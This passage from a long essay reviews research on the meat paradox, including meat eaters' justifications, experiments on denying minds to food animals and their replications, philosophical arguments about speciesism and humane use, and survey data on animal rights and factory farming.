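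Both parts correlate with eating more meat and with social dominance orientation, and domination also correlates with right-wing authoritarianism. Ioannidou, Harlow and colleagues (2025), in *Why the right resists veg(etari)anism*, treat resistance to vegetarian diets as an ideological commitment to animal products. But people can hold an ideology sincerely. If Helen really accepts the beliefs she grew up with, they are part of what she values, as is her belief that cruelty is wrong, which she also got from others.

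### Reasons and rationalizations

Psychologists often call the 4Ns rationalizations, meaning reasons people give for something they would do anyway. The surveys alone do not support that claim. People asked why it's okay to eat bread would probably also say that people have always eaten it, that everybody does, that it is nourishing and that it tastes good, and those answers would not show that they felt guilty about eating it.

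One way to test whether a justification is someone's real reason is to see how they respond to evidence against it. Suppose Helen says she buys chicken because her children need it, and a dietitian she trusts shows her that they would grow just as well on beans and eggs. If necessity was her real reason, she should at least consider buying less. If she immediately says that they would never eat beans, and then that chicken is traditional on Sundays, necessity probably had little influence on her choice. She might have had several sincere reasons all along, however, so it is stronger evidence if she gives up a reason and neither her shopping nor her confidence in her choice changes.

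Some evidence suggests that people treat facts about the animals they eat this selectively. In one experiment that Gradidge and colleagues describe, people who learned that an animal was intelligent gave it higher moral standing if it was fictional or one that people don't usually eat, but not if it was a pig. The experiment concerns beliefs about animals rather than the 4Ns themselves. "Nice" would be hard to test with evidence, since Helen is the best authority on whether she likes roast chicken. It may well be the most honest of the four, whether or not it is a good excuse.

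A second test is whether people justify eating meat only when something threatens their good opinion of themselves. In a 2014 study by Rothgerber, meat eaters confronted with a vegetarian justified eating meat more than a control group did, or reported eating less of it. Buttlar and Walther (2018), in *Measuring the meat paradox*, found that more ambivalent meat eaters used such strategies more. Both results are what one would expect if discomfort produces justifications. But the second is only a correlation, and a thoughtful person who sees two sides to a question might have more to say about it without feeling they need an excuse.

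People endorse the 4Ns to nearly the same degree when they take the scale twice, both in the original study and in Türkiye, without being threatened either time. This is evidence against the idea that people use these justifications only under threat. A defender of that idea could reply that the scale's sixteen questions about whether it's okay to eat meat are themselves threatening.

Another experiment shows how flexible the threat account can be. In *Dealing With the Meat Paradox*, Buttlar and Walther (2019) had 92 German meat eaters write about either their own death or watching television. Participants then sorted words as positive or negative right after seeing pictures of food. The researchers took faster responses to positive words as a sign of a more positive view of the dish. Those who had written about television were ambivalent about both meat and plant dishes. Those who had written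 about death viewed plant dishes more positively and meat somewhat more negatively, although the shift for meat was not statistically significant.

Buttlar and Walther had predicted this, and they interpret it as people disguising how much they endorse meat. But the participants might just have liked steak less after thinking about corpses. And if praising meat and liking it less are both ways of coping with the conflict, it's hard to say what a meat eater could do under threat that would count against the theory.

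The same difficulty arises with people who know the subject well. In a 2019 study, environmental researchers who ate meat said that technology would solve the problem, that food choices are complicated, that they lacked willpower, or that only changes to the whole system would help. The study concluded that these reasons were coherent. Gradidge and colleagues suggest that the researchers may only have been better at producing reasons that sound coherent. If so, good arguments are as suspect as bad ones, and the label "rationalization" no longer distinguishes between them.

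It might be more useful to check whether a person accepts the same reason when they have nothing at stake. If Helen's son says he copied his homework because everyone does, she probably won't accept that. If she thinks "everyone does it" is a fine reason for eating chicken but a poor one for copying homework, she needs another principle to explain the difference. An assistant could learn more about her values by asking for that principle than by counting how often she says that meat is normal.

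### Confronting people, and what is left afterward

The theory seems to predict that Helen will justify herself more if someone points out her inconsistency. In a master's thesis, Hoogstins tested such a confrontation in a randomized trial and found that people who had been confronted justified eating meat neither more nor less than those who hadn't. A weak confrontation would produce the same result, so this does not refute the theory, but it is a reason to doubt that confronting people reliably makes them justify themselves more. Hoogstins also found that respondents who rushed through the survey used justifications about animals more than those who took their time, so some of these may be stock answers that people give without much thought.

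Some researchers report that confrontation can backfire. People who feel pushed do the opposite, or decide that the issue matters less than they had thought, which psychologists call reactance. Faunalytics' *Don't Tell Me What To Do!* notes that this can happen even when a message agrees with a person's values, so an angry reply from Helen would not prove that she doesn't care about chickens.

The main evidence that Gradidge and colleagues give comes from a 2019 study by Feinberg and others, who showed people videos of animal suffering in meat production. Some viewers, whom they labeled "decreasers", came to see eating meat as less of a moral issue over time and were less likely than other viewers to cut down on meat. But a group selected because its ratings fell will always show falling ratings. To show that the videos caused the fall, researchers would have to find fewer decreasers among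 people who watched something else.

Dissonance can also change people's attitudes in the animals' favor, at least for as long as an experiment lasts. Buttlar and Pauer describe an experiment by Silva Souza and O'Dwyer in which meat eaters read about the harm that meat does to animals or the environment. The text caused dissonance, and readers became more willing to cut down on animal products and more positive about going without meat. A text about the risks to their own health did not have this effect.

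Discomfort about eating meat may not last long. In one French study that Gradidge and colleagues review, people's discomfort and their willingness to eat less meat both declined within two weeks. They had come to doubt the information, or had compared eating meat with worse things. If Helen's assistant had asked her about chickens the day after the documentary and again two weeks later, she might have given two quite different answers. The later answer could be her considered view after the shock wore off, or she could have talked herself out of something she had learned from the shock.

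Vegetarians who sometimes eat meat face a similar conflict. Helen's brother, who buys a packet of bacon each month, might point to all the days he ate no meat, say he is vegetarian mainly for his health, and promise to do better. Gradidge and colleagues report all three responses from vegetarians who had eaten meat. Each lets him keep calling himself a vegetarian without denying that he ate the bacon. Unlike most justifications for eating meat, though, the promise commits him to a change, and his next receipts could show that he broke it.

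In a study that followed meat eaters through their daily lives, Pauer and others found that people first dealt with dissonance by denying responsibility for having chosen meat. When the conflict returned, their evaluations of meat tended to become more consistent, and they did not repeat the denial. Buttlar and Pauer take this as a sign that recurring conflict can push people to try more seriously to resolve it. Evaluations can become more consistent because people like meat less or because they mind less about what happens to animals, so one shopper might stop buying chicken while another keeps buying it and no longer feels uneasy.

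## Denying minds to the animals people eat

A meat eater can feel less troubled by what happens to chickens by deciding that chickens don't feel very much. Psychologists call this mind denial, or dementalizing, which means attributing less capacity to think, feel or suffer to an animal because one eats it. Unlike most of the 4Ns, it is a belief about the animal itself, and it may be false. The hard part of demonstrating mind denial is showing that eating the animal changes the belief. Someone who eats prawns after concluding that they feel little is not engaging in mind denial, even if she is wrong about them.

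### Eating beef and judging cows

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian asked people to eat either dried beef or dried nuts, then judge the moral status and mental states of a cow. The beef eaters felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave the cow lower moral status. They also listed fewer animals that deserved their concern, according to Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption In Denial Of Moral Status To Animals*. Because the researchers decided who ate what, the difference can't be due to people who care less about cows choosing beef. But the beef affected ratings of the cow's mind only indirectly, through a statistical link with another measure, so the experiment is better evidence that eating meat lowers concern than that it leads people to deny minds.

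Eating beef also reminds people that cows are food, and that thought alone might change how they see a cow, even without discomfort. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, tested this with an animal their participants had no part in eating. They had 80 Americans read about Bennett's tree kangaroo, which lives in Papua New Guinea. One group read only a short description of the animal. A second also read that storms often knock tree kangaroos out of trees and kill them. A third read that local people collect and cook the ones storms kill, and a fourth that local people hunt and cook them.

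Participants then rated how much a tree kangaroo would suffer if someone harmed it. The two groups that had read about cooking gave lower ratings, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. It made no difference whether the animal had died in a storm or people had killed it. Participants who gave lower ratings for suffering also thought the animal less deserving of moral treatment, but the food description had no statistically significant effect on how deserving they thought it was.

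None of the Americans in Bratanova and colleagues' study had been to Papua New Guinea, so they had no guilt about eating tree kangaroo. The researchers think that classing an animal as food draws attention to its tenderness and flavor and away from qualities irrelevant to a meal, including its pain. Most participants presumably ate meat, so they could have been defending meat eating in general, but that explanation is less direct.

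Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, tried to isolate a motive for denying minds to animals in three studies of Australian students. In the first, 71 students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as fear, pain, memory and planning, and answered questions about eating each one. With eight vegetarians excluded, students were less willing to eat the animals they rated higher in mental capacity (r = –.42). They also expected to feel worse about eating those animals (r = .77) and thought it more wrong (r = .80).

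In the second study, 66 students who ate meat saw pictures of a cow and a sheep, each surrounded by grass. They read that the first animal would move to another paddock and spend most of its time grazing. Some minutes later, they read that the second would go to an abattoir and be sold in supermarkets as meat. They rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the animal bound for slaughter 4.08. The animal bound for slaughter always came second, so the students might have become less generous as they went on. But 57 vegetarians gave almost the same ratings both times (5.06 and 5.07), which counts against that explanation, although the two groups also differed in other ways. The vegetarians were older, and the researchers recruited them near a vegetarian restaurant.

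Classing an animal as food could still explain the result, since only the second animal was going to be meat. The third study addressed this possibility. Students first rated a cow or a sheep, spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task, and then had to agree to eat whatever food the researchers gave them. Eight of the 128 refused. The other 120 wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat and others an apple. While the experimenters went to fetch plates, the students rated the animal they had written about. Among those expecting an apple, the average rating hardly changed from the first animal to the second (4.40 to 4.38). Among those expecting meat, it fell from 4.31 to 4.03.

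Both groups had thought of cattle or sheep as food while writing their essays, so classifying the animals as food can't easily explain why only one group lowered its ratings. This makes the third study the best evidence that people deny minds to animals to feel more comfortable about their own meal. The evidence that denial does make them more comfortable is weaker. Students who lowered their ratings more reported slightly fewer negative feelings (r = –.19), as they would if denial brought relief. But the correlation might also arise because students who never cared much about these animals lowered their ratings readily and felt fine.

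### Larger repetitions

In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies in a larger, preregistered experiment. They recruited 1,000 Americans online and analyzed the answers of 959 meat eaters. To keep the survey short, they had each person rate 8 of the 32 animals as well as the cow and the lamb.

In the replication, the correlation between an animal's perceived mind and people's willingness to eat it was –.45 (95% confidence interval –.69 to –.12), close to the original –.42. Perceived mind correlated at .80 with how bad people would feel about eating the animal (originally .77) and at .83 with how wrong they thought it was (originally .80). The replication's abstract swaps the original .77 and .80, but the 2012 paper and the replication's results table give them as above.

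These correlations compare animals by their average ratings, so the 959 people provide only 32 data points, one per animal. Jacobs and colleagues also compared people, by averaging each person's ratings across animals. Consistent with the meat paradox, people who saw more mind in animals felt worse about eating them (r = .25) and thought it more wrong (r = .24), but were barely less willing to do it (r = –.06).

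Learning that an animal would become meat lowered its rating from 4.81 to 4.66, an effect of *d* = 0.30 (0.24 to 0.37), compared with 0.40 in the original study. Both studies calculated Cohen's *d* by dividing the average change in ratings by the standard deviation of those changes, which is small because most people changed their ratings only a little. The effect is very reliable but small, since the fall is only about 0.15 standard deviations when compared with the ordinary spread of ratings.

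Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, ran two preregistered variations with Americans who had first picked a meat dish to cook in the coming week. They report smaller values of *d*, 0.15 and 0.11, but they used the ordinary spread of ratings. On that common measure, their results are close to those of the replication:

| Experiment | Meat eaters | Rating without reminder | Rating with reminder of slaughter | Fall in standard deviations of ratings |
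|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, second study | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.26 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 232 | 4.98 | 4.86 | 0.11 |

In their first study, Tan and colleagues varied which animal came first. The order made no difference, so the fixed order in the other experiments probably doesn't explain the effect. In their second study, some participants saw a picture of the slaughter and others only read about it. The picture lowered ratings, but the text alone had no detectable effect (5.01 to 4.97), even though the text-only version was closer to the original experiment. Jacobs and colleagues did find an effect with text alone, but they asked about "this animal", while Tan and colleagues asked in their second study about cows or pigs in general. People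 may be slower to revise their view of a whole species. Kunst and Hohle also found no effect in a 2016 experiment.

Tan and colleagues also asked who denies minds most. If denial is a way of coping with conflict, people who care more about animals should deny more because they feel more conflict. But in the first study, neither empathy for animals nor a sense of solidarity with them made a detectable difference, and general compassion made none in either study. People more committed to eating meat did deny minds more strongly, but only in the second study. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who care a lot may stay conflicted or give up meat altogether, which would exclude them from a sample of meat eaters. Even if that is right, the dissonance account still lacks one of its predicted results.

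Neither team repeated the study in which students expected to eat meat within minutes. The finding that people credit an animal with less mind when they learn it will become meat has held up, but Bratanova and colleagues' explanation also predicts it. The claim that people do this to protect their own meat-eating still depends heavily on one laboratory study of 120 students. A convincing test would repeat that study's comparison with several hundred people who all think about the same animal as food, but only some of whom are about to eat it.

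### Whether people eat the animals they already think simple

Perhaps Helen eats chickens and not dogs partly because she has always thought chickens were stupid. On this view, beliefs about animals' minds help to influence what people eat. The correlation of –.45 fits this account and mind denial equally well. The experiments with captions do show some influence in the other direction, but the effect of 0.15 standard deviations is small enough that both influences could easily exist.

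One way to separate the two accounts is to check whether people underrate the minds of the particular animals they eat. In the British survey *Man's best friends*, people credited pigs with less mind than other large mammals, chickens with less than parrots, and fish with less than frogs and snakes. Mind denial would produce this pattern. But people may have rated parrots higher because parrots can talk, and they also rated pigeons below parrots, although few Britons eat pigeon.

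The same survey gives a reason to doubt that beliefs about animals' minds determine what people eat. Respondents found eating pigs, chickens and fish more acceptable than their ratings of those animals' minds would predict. They were also reluctant to accept eating some animals that aren't usually eaten in Britain, even though they thought those animals had simple minds.

In *Minding some animals but not others*, Ioannidou found that vegetarians and pescatarians distinguished between dairy cows and beef cows, and between laying hens and chickens reared for meat, in ways that suited their own diets. A dairy cow and a beef cow have much the same mind, so these people can't be choosing their food simply by how clever they think the species is.

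The correlation between how edible people find an animal and how much mind they think it has may depend on which animals researchers include. In *Animal Images Database*, Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019) had 509 people each rate photographs of 12 animals, from a set of 120, for how edible the animals were and how well they could think and feel. Jacobs and colleagues say that edibility and mind were unrelated in these data, and attribute this to an excess of mammals and birds among the photographs. But 23 of the 32 animals on their own list are mammals or birds. Their replication used almost the same list as the original study, so it can't show whether the result holds for other animals, and they accept that it doesn't hold for every set.

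### Accepting that pigs are clever

People can also grant that an animal has a mind but give that fact little weight. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) began with an invented alien animal, the trablan, so that no participant had a history of eating it. Their first study had 59 American participants. Of those who read that trablans solve problems and use tools, 93.5% voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7% of those who read that trablans can't learn even simple rules.

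The second study covered 143 British people who ate pork. Each read that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either smarter or less smart than dogs, and that people somewhere farm them for food. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the moral standing of smart animals higher than that of less smart ones, by 23 points for trablans, 16 for tapirs and 9 for pigs. This last difference was not statistically significant, and Piazza and Loughnan conclude that intelligence had no impact on how people judged pigs. Participants who read that pigs were smart did believe it, and rated their intelligence about as high as that of smart tapirs.

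Gradidge and colleagues repeat that conclusion in their review, but the data don't establish it. Showing that intelligence counts for less in pigs requires evidence that the three increases differ, and the test for a difference was not significant (p = .319). The sample was too small to determine whether the true increase for pigs is zero or the same as for tapirs.

The third study is stronger. Among 117 British participants, some judged pigs for themselves, while others predicted how John, a dog owner whose favorite food is bacon, would judge them. Reading that pigs are smarter than dogs, rather than less smart, raised participants' own ratings by 9 points and their predictions for John by 30. This time the difference between the increases was significant, and a second analysis with 168 people gave a similar result. Piazza and Loughnan take this to mean that people recognize that intelligence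 matters but disregard it when their own food is at stake. Alternatively, people may overestimate how much a fact will change someone else's mind. The real bacon eaters in the study moved by only 9 points, so the predictions about John were probably wrong.

In *Animals Like Us*, Choueiki, Geuens and Vermeir (2021) showed 275 people a pack of beef burgers, sometimes with a sticker about cows. A sticker about cows' capacity for pain reduced people's intention to buy the burgers more than stickers about cows' intelligence or sociability did. When the researchers worded all three messages negatively, the stickers worked equally well, so how unpleasant a message is may matter more than its subject. The study measured intentions rather than purchases, but it shows that information about an animal's mind can affect people even while they are looking at its meat.

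### When a meal changes what someone says

The experiment with beef and nuts suggests that what Helen says about chickens may depend partly on what she has just eaten. If what she says and what she buys both favour the £4 chicken, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of what she values than it seems.

The effect in a single session, a fall of 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, is too small to notice in one person's answers or to stop someone caring about animals. Bastian and colleagues suggest that many such episodes over a lifetime could add up to a settled view of the animal, so that meat eaters gradually stop feeling any conflict. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this. Meat eaters credit cows and sheep with less mind than vegetarians do, but this may be because people who see more mind in cows are more likely to become vegetarians.

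If mind denial has a lasting effect, surveys would understate how much people would care about animals had they never eaten meat. But people also overstate their concern because they want to look good. We have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, and researchers can't simply correct for mind denial because nobody knows how large its long-term effect is.

The assistant could ask Helen how people should treat an unfamiliar animal with the same abilities as a chicken. If she wants much better treatment for it than for chickens, either eating chickens has lowered her concern or she thinks people owe something different to animals raised for food. Her explanation might help show which. If chickens feel more than she believes, mind denial is also partly a factual mistake. Correcting it might change what she wants to buy without changing her values, so a model that infers values from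 behavior has to allow for false beliefs.

### Jaquet's debunking argument

In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, the philosopher François Jaquet uses this research to argue against the belief that human interests matter much more than the comparable interests of other animals. On this view, a pig's interest in avoiding a certain amount of pain counts for much less than a human's interest in avoiding the same amount. The belief is common. In one American study, 90% of respondents felt obliged to show concern for dogs but only 51% for pigs, according to the University of Kent's *People feeling threatened by vegetarianism care less about animals*. The study compares attitudes toward different animals, not toward animals and humans, but it suggests how readily people give different species different weight. Jaquet (2025) has since defended the claim that speciesism is widespread against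 several philosophers who doubt it.

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. If Helen thinks her son is the best footballer on his team only because he is her son, she would think so however badly he played, so her belief is no evidence of his talent. Jaquet applies this kind of argument to meat eaters, who he thinks relieve the discomfort of the meat paradox partly by coming to believe that animal suffering matters much less than human suffering. Their need to feel better would produce that belief whether or not it was true, so Jaquet concludes that the belief is unjustified, though it could still be true.

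Michael Bertrand and a coauthor reply that people may already be speciesist and that dissonance may only strengthen the belief. They argue that this explains the experimental results at least as well as Jaquet's account. This is a good reply because the experiments measure how far people's answers move from a starting point and provide very little evidence about how people reached that starting point. If Helen gave human interests ten times the weight of a chicken's before lunch and eleven times afterward, dissonance would explain the increase. Jaquet would have to show that dissonance, or something equally unreliable, also explains the original ten. He could appeal to the lifetime of small adjustments that Bastian and colleagues describe, but nobody has measured those.

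Most of the experiments also concern the belief that animals have limited minds, which is slightly different from speciesism. Someone who thinks a chicken feels little will think it has only a small interest in avoiding harm, but she can still hold that equal interests deserve equal weight. The more mind she denies to chickens, the less she needs speciesism to justify eating them. The experiment with beef and nuts is more relevant to Jaquet's argument, because eating beef lowered the moral status people gave a cow. The study with John is also more relevant, because people accepted that pigs were intelligent but gave that intelligence little weight. Neither study can show where the speciesist belief first came from.

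If Jaquet is right, Helen has no good reason to rank human interests so far above a chicken's. She may still rank them that way, and an assistant trying to learn her values would have to decide whether to count a belief she holds for bad reasons.

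## Whether caring about animals and eating them can be consistent

Psychologists who study dissociation and mind denial assume that Helen has a conflict to manage. She may not have one. Many people think it is fine to kill a chicken for food but wrong to make it miserable. If that is what Helen means when she says that animal suffering matters, she can roast a chicken on Sunday without contradicting herself. The supposed inconsistency is easier to examine as an argument:

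1. It is wrong to harm animals without need.
2. Eating meat harms animals.
3. Helen does not need to eat meat.
4. Helen eats meat.

It follows that Helen is doing something wrong. She could consistently believe the four premises and this conclusion, although she would be acting against her beliefs. Her beliefs conflict only if she accepts the premises and also thinks she is doing nothing wrong. Most people do think eating meat is acceptable. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 86% said eating chicken was morally acceptable and 78% said the same of pigs. If these people are consistent, they must reject one of the premises.

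### Which premise meat eaters reject

Someone who thinks animals don't matter rejects the first premise, but few people say this. Only 3% of Americans told Gallup that animals need little protection "since they are just animals" (Riffkin, 2015, *In U.S., More Say Animals Should Have Same Rights as People*).

A meat eater rejects the second premise if she thinks that chickens feel very little, or that her own purchase makes no difference to how many chickens farmers rear. The first view is also unpopular, at least when people answer a general question. In a 2017 survey of 1,094 American adults by the Sentience Institute, a think tank, 87.3% agreed that farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain and discomfort as humans. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers them.

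People who say their health depends on meat reject the third premise. To test how much need matters, YouGov asked people to imagine substitutes that matched meat in taste, nutrition and cost. Even then, 40% said they would support farming and eating animals, and 31% said they would oppose it. Some of the 40% may have been thinking of farmers' jobs, but most of them probably didn't think need is what makes eating meat acceptable. A meat eater could answer the argument by saying that pleasure is a kind of need, but the same reply would excuse anyone who enjoys bullfighting.

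The fourth premise is hard to deny, though Helen's brother, the self-described vegetarian who buys bacon every month, might try.

Holders of the humane-use view think people may use and kill animals for food if they treat them well. They have a different objection, which is that the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "harm". If "harm" means suffering, they accept that harming animals without need is wrong, but deny that eating meat always involves suffering, because a farmer could give a chicken a good life and a quick death. If "harm" also covers a painless death, they agree that eating meat harms animals, but deny that such a death is wrong just because people could have eaten something else.

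Whether a meat eater is in conflict depends on what she objects to. Aaltola (2019), in *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore’s Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*, makes this point about people who act against their own judgment. Someone who objects only to factory farming acts against her judgment when she eats factory-farmed meat, while someone who objects to all animal products does so whenever she eats an egg. Aaltola adds that many meat eaters believe they are following their own reasoning or feelings, and these people are not in conflict.

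### The case for humane use

Budolfson (2015), *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?*, presents an argument by analogy that the cruelty of most farms is not a reason to give up meat altogether. Suppose an evil cartel takes over most of the world's corn production and uses slave labor to grow it. Shoppers would have strong reasons to avoid the cartel's corn, but they would not have to give up corn if they could buy it from ethical local farmers for an extra dollar a bag. Similarly, someone appalled by factory farms could buy meat from a farm where the animals live very well and die humanely. Budolfson does not endorse this argument and takes no position on whether eating humanely produced meat is right.

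One difference is that the ethical corn farmers don't kill anyone. A defender of humane use therefore has to explain why killing a healthy chicken is acceptable when killing a healthy person is not. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote in 1990 that animals, unlike humans, "do not have claims to not be killed", and that it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Her example doesn't justify killing a chicken for food, since saving five chickens is a better reason for killing one than wanting to eat it. But if chickens have no claim to not be killed, the person who kills one needs only a reasonably good reason.

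Thomson's position might rest on the idea that a chicken can suffer but probably has no plans for next year that its death would frustrate. Someone who thinks death is so bad for people because it frustrates their plans can care a great deal about how chickens live and very little about when they die. A person could reach this moral position without needing to justify eating meat. It is less convincing for animals that might look further ahead, such as pigs.

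The defender can add that a well-kept chicken has a life worth living, which it would not have had if nobody ate chicken. Budolfson gives a version of this argument in which animals on a humane farm live far better than they could expect to in the wild, so there is nothing objectionable about creating them and later ending their lives. The comparison with the wild seems beside the point, because a broiler chicken would not exist if no farmer had hatched it. It is better to compare its short, good life with never having lived.

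Critics answer that a good life makes an early death worse. Chickens can live for many years, but most on factory farms die within two months, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023). If a farmer who treats chickens well kills them at a similar age, each chicken loses years that would have been worth living, and it loses more if the farm is better. The defender can reply that the farmer could not have afforded to keep the chicken for years, so those years were never available.

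That reply would not excuse parents who had a child they could afford to keep for only ten years and then killed it painlessly. The child's life might have been worth living, but the child also had a right not to be killed. So the argument from a life worth living works only for animals that have no such right. Someone who agrees with Thomson about chickens may find the case for humane use quite strong, but good treatment on the farm will not persuade someone who thinks a chicken has a right to its life.

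### Different moral rules for animals and humans

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing, the principle of "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Utilitarians think people should do whatever produces the most good overall, even if it means harming a few to benefit many. Kant held that people may not be treated this way because they are rational. Under this principle, a farmer could kill one pig to save five, but a doctor could not do the same with patients.

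In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) ran ten studies with 4,662 participants to test whether ordinary people think like this. In the first, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect ten healthy ones who would otherwise have lived. Depending on the participant's group, the individuals were humans, dogs, pigs or one of three other species, and the ten always belonged to the same species as the hundred.

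Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). They also said how many individuals the sacrifice would have to save for killing the ten to be permissible, or that killing them was never right.

| Species | Average rating | Said it was never right |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% |

Participants were clearly more willing to sacrifice animals than people. But Nozick's principle doesn't describe their answers well, because anyone who only added up costs and benefits for pigs would approve of sacrificing ten to save a hundred. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply the same sort of rule against harm to every species, and that the rule gets weaker as they value the species less.

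The difference arose partly because participants thought animals suffer less and have simpler minds than humans, which could itself be mind denial. But in other studies, people remained more willing to sacrifice animals even when told that the animals were more intelligent and could suffer more than some humans. So most people seem to give animals some weight, but less than humans, as the humane-use view requires.

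The experiment doesn't show that this weight is low enough to justify killing a pig for bacon. Participants were deciding whether to kill some pigs to save more pigs, which is a much better reason than wanting bacon. A quarter of those asked about pigs said no number of saved pigs could justify killing ten, and most of that quarter presumably eat meat. The meat eaters among them may think infecting an animal with a deadly virus is crueler than slaughtering it. Otherwise, it is hard to see how they could accept killing pigs for the taste of pork but not to save other pigs.

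YouGov asked people whether they would rescue a person from one sinking boat or pigs from another. Only 7% would save one pig over the person, and 10% would save a hundred pigs. For dogs, the figures were 14% and 23%. These answers show that people value human lives far above those of pigs, but they are weak evidence of whether people value the pleasure of eating a chicken above the chicken's life.

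### What people tell Gallup about animal rights

In the best-known question on this subject, Gallup (2003) asked Americans which of three views came closest to their own: that animals have "the exact same rights as people" not to be harmed or exploited, that they deserve some protection but people may still use them for human benefit, or that they don't need much protection. The same rights were chosen by 25%, some protection by 71% and little protection by 3%. Riffkin reports that in May 2015 the figures were 32%, 62% and 3%. Gallup asked only 497 people the 2015 question, with a margin of error of five percentage points, so the rise in support for the same rights is probably real but its size is uncertain.

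The 62% are the most likely to hold the humane-use view, but the answer they chose does not mention food or killing. A person could choose it because she approves of wool and guide dogs. When YouGov asked what affects whether it is acceptable to eat an animal, 53% said humane slaughter was very important and 48% said the same of clean and comfortable living conditions. On the humane-use view, living conditions should matter at least as much as slaughter, because an animal's life lasts far longer than its slaughter.

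Futureye's *Commodity or Sentient Being?* (2018) reports on a survey of 1,521 people in Australia, commissioned by the federal agriculture department, in which 95% saw farm animal welfare as a concern. Respondents agreed strongly that animals should be free from unnecessary pain, but agreed less with activists who say that breeding and killing animals for food is unfair. This is what one would expect if many of them accepted humane use. But they were also less inclined to agree that intensive farming is indefensible, which suggests that some of them have a fairly undemanding standard for what counts as humane.

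The humane-use view cannot explain the 32% who said animals should have the same rights as people. People have a right not to be eaten, however well they are treated beforehand. The Week's *One-third of Americans think animals should have the same rights as people* reports that only 5% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in a 2012 Gallup poll. Even if all of those vegetarians were among the 32%, more than four in five of that group (27 of the 32 percentage points) would be meat eaters.

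Many of them probably didn't mean it literally. In Gallup's 2003 poll, among people who said that animals deserve exactly the same rights as humans, 55% opposed banning all hunting, 44% opposed banning medical research on laboratory animals, and 23% opposed strict laws on the treatment of farm animals. Gallup suggested that "same rights" might be an overstatement and that people might have thought of pets when they heard the question. Someone who opposes even strict farm laws has probably picked the kindest-sounding answer. But a large group might have meant what they said, and most of them ate meat. Their position is inconsistent unless they reject another premise or admit they are doing wrong.

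Gallup does not seem to have repeated the question since 2015. In a similarly worded poll of 1,044 Americans published by The Conversation, nearly half said that animals deserve the exact same rights as people. The interviews and setting differed from Gallup's, so the higher figure may not reflect a change of mind. Faunalytics' *Public Support For Animal Protection In The United States* reports that 67% of 2,074 US residents surveyed in August 2024 agreed with a milder claim, that the law should give animals more rights than objects or property. Someone who holds the humane-use view could readily agree with that.

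### Where the meat comes from

On the humane-use view, Helen may eat a chicken that lived well, but few chickens do. Campaigners estimate that 70% to 85% of farmed animals in the UK live on intensive farms. In the United States, the share was about 99% in 2022, according to Our World in Data. Worldwide, it may be about 74% of land animals, or 94% if farmed fish are included, but the global figures are very uncertain.

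The American estimate comes from a Sentience Institute spreadsheet, *US Factory Farming Estimates (Animals Alive at Present)* (2024), which puts the factory-farmed share at 99.96% for chickens reared for meat, 98.6% for pigs and 74.9% for cows. There are no national data on how individual farms treat their animals, so the institute classified farms by their number of animals, which means a large free-range flock counts as factory-farmed. The exact cutoff hardly matters for chickens, because farms that sell at least 100,000 birds a year account for 99.6% of sales. It matters much more for cows, because farms with at least 100 cattle hold 83% of them, while those with at least 500 hold only 58%.

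These differences between species suggest that holders of the humane-use view should be most careful about chicken. A cow is more likely than a chicken to have spent time outdoors and, according to Caviola and colleagues, produces about 200 times as much meat. If Helen wanted to keep eating meat but cause less suffering, she could replace some of her roast chickens with beef, although beef would cost her more and be worse for the climate.

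Conscientious omnivores eat meat but try to buy it only from farms that treat animals well. Many Americans seem to think they already do this. The Sentience Institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019) cites the institute's 2017 poll, in which 75% of adults said they usually bought humane products. The poll's questionnaire, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Livestock treatment and animal pain* (2026), gives enough space and good health as examples of humane treatment.

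The 75% can't all be right. If three quarters of adults got more than half of their animal products from humane farms, and ate about as much as everyone else, those farms would have to supply at least 37.5% of all animal products (0.75 × 0.5). But even for beef, only about 25% comes from farms that the institute does not class as factory farms, and for chicken the share is close to zero. Some respondents may have thought a clean indoor shed was humane enough, and others may have bought free-range products from large farms, but many must be wrong about where their meat comes from.

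That mistake would help explain why so few people let welfare affect their shopping, since a shopper who believes her chicken lived well has no reason to hesitate. Innovate Animal Ag's *American Views on Technology in Animal Agriculture* reports that only 30% of Americans have ever hesitated to buy meat or eggs because of concerns about animal welfare, though 65% think it important that food companies find new ways to guarantee humane treatment. The group promotes farm technology and has an interest in finding that people want better farms rather than less meat.

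Price is another explanation. In Eating Better's British survey, *Public attitudes survey 2024* (2024), it was the main barrier to buying "better" meat and dairy. Budolfson accepts that low-income families may be unable to afford humanely produced meat. But on the humane-use view, people who can't afford a decent chicken every week should eat chicken less often. Helen could buy one free-range bird for £11 and eat beans on the other two Sundays, instead of buying three of the £4 birds for £12.

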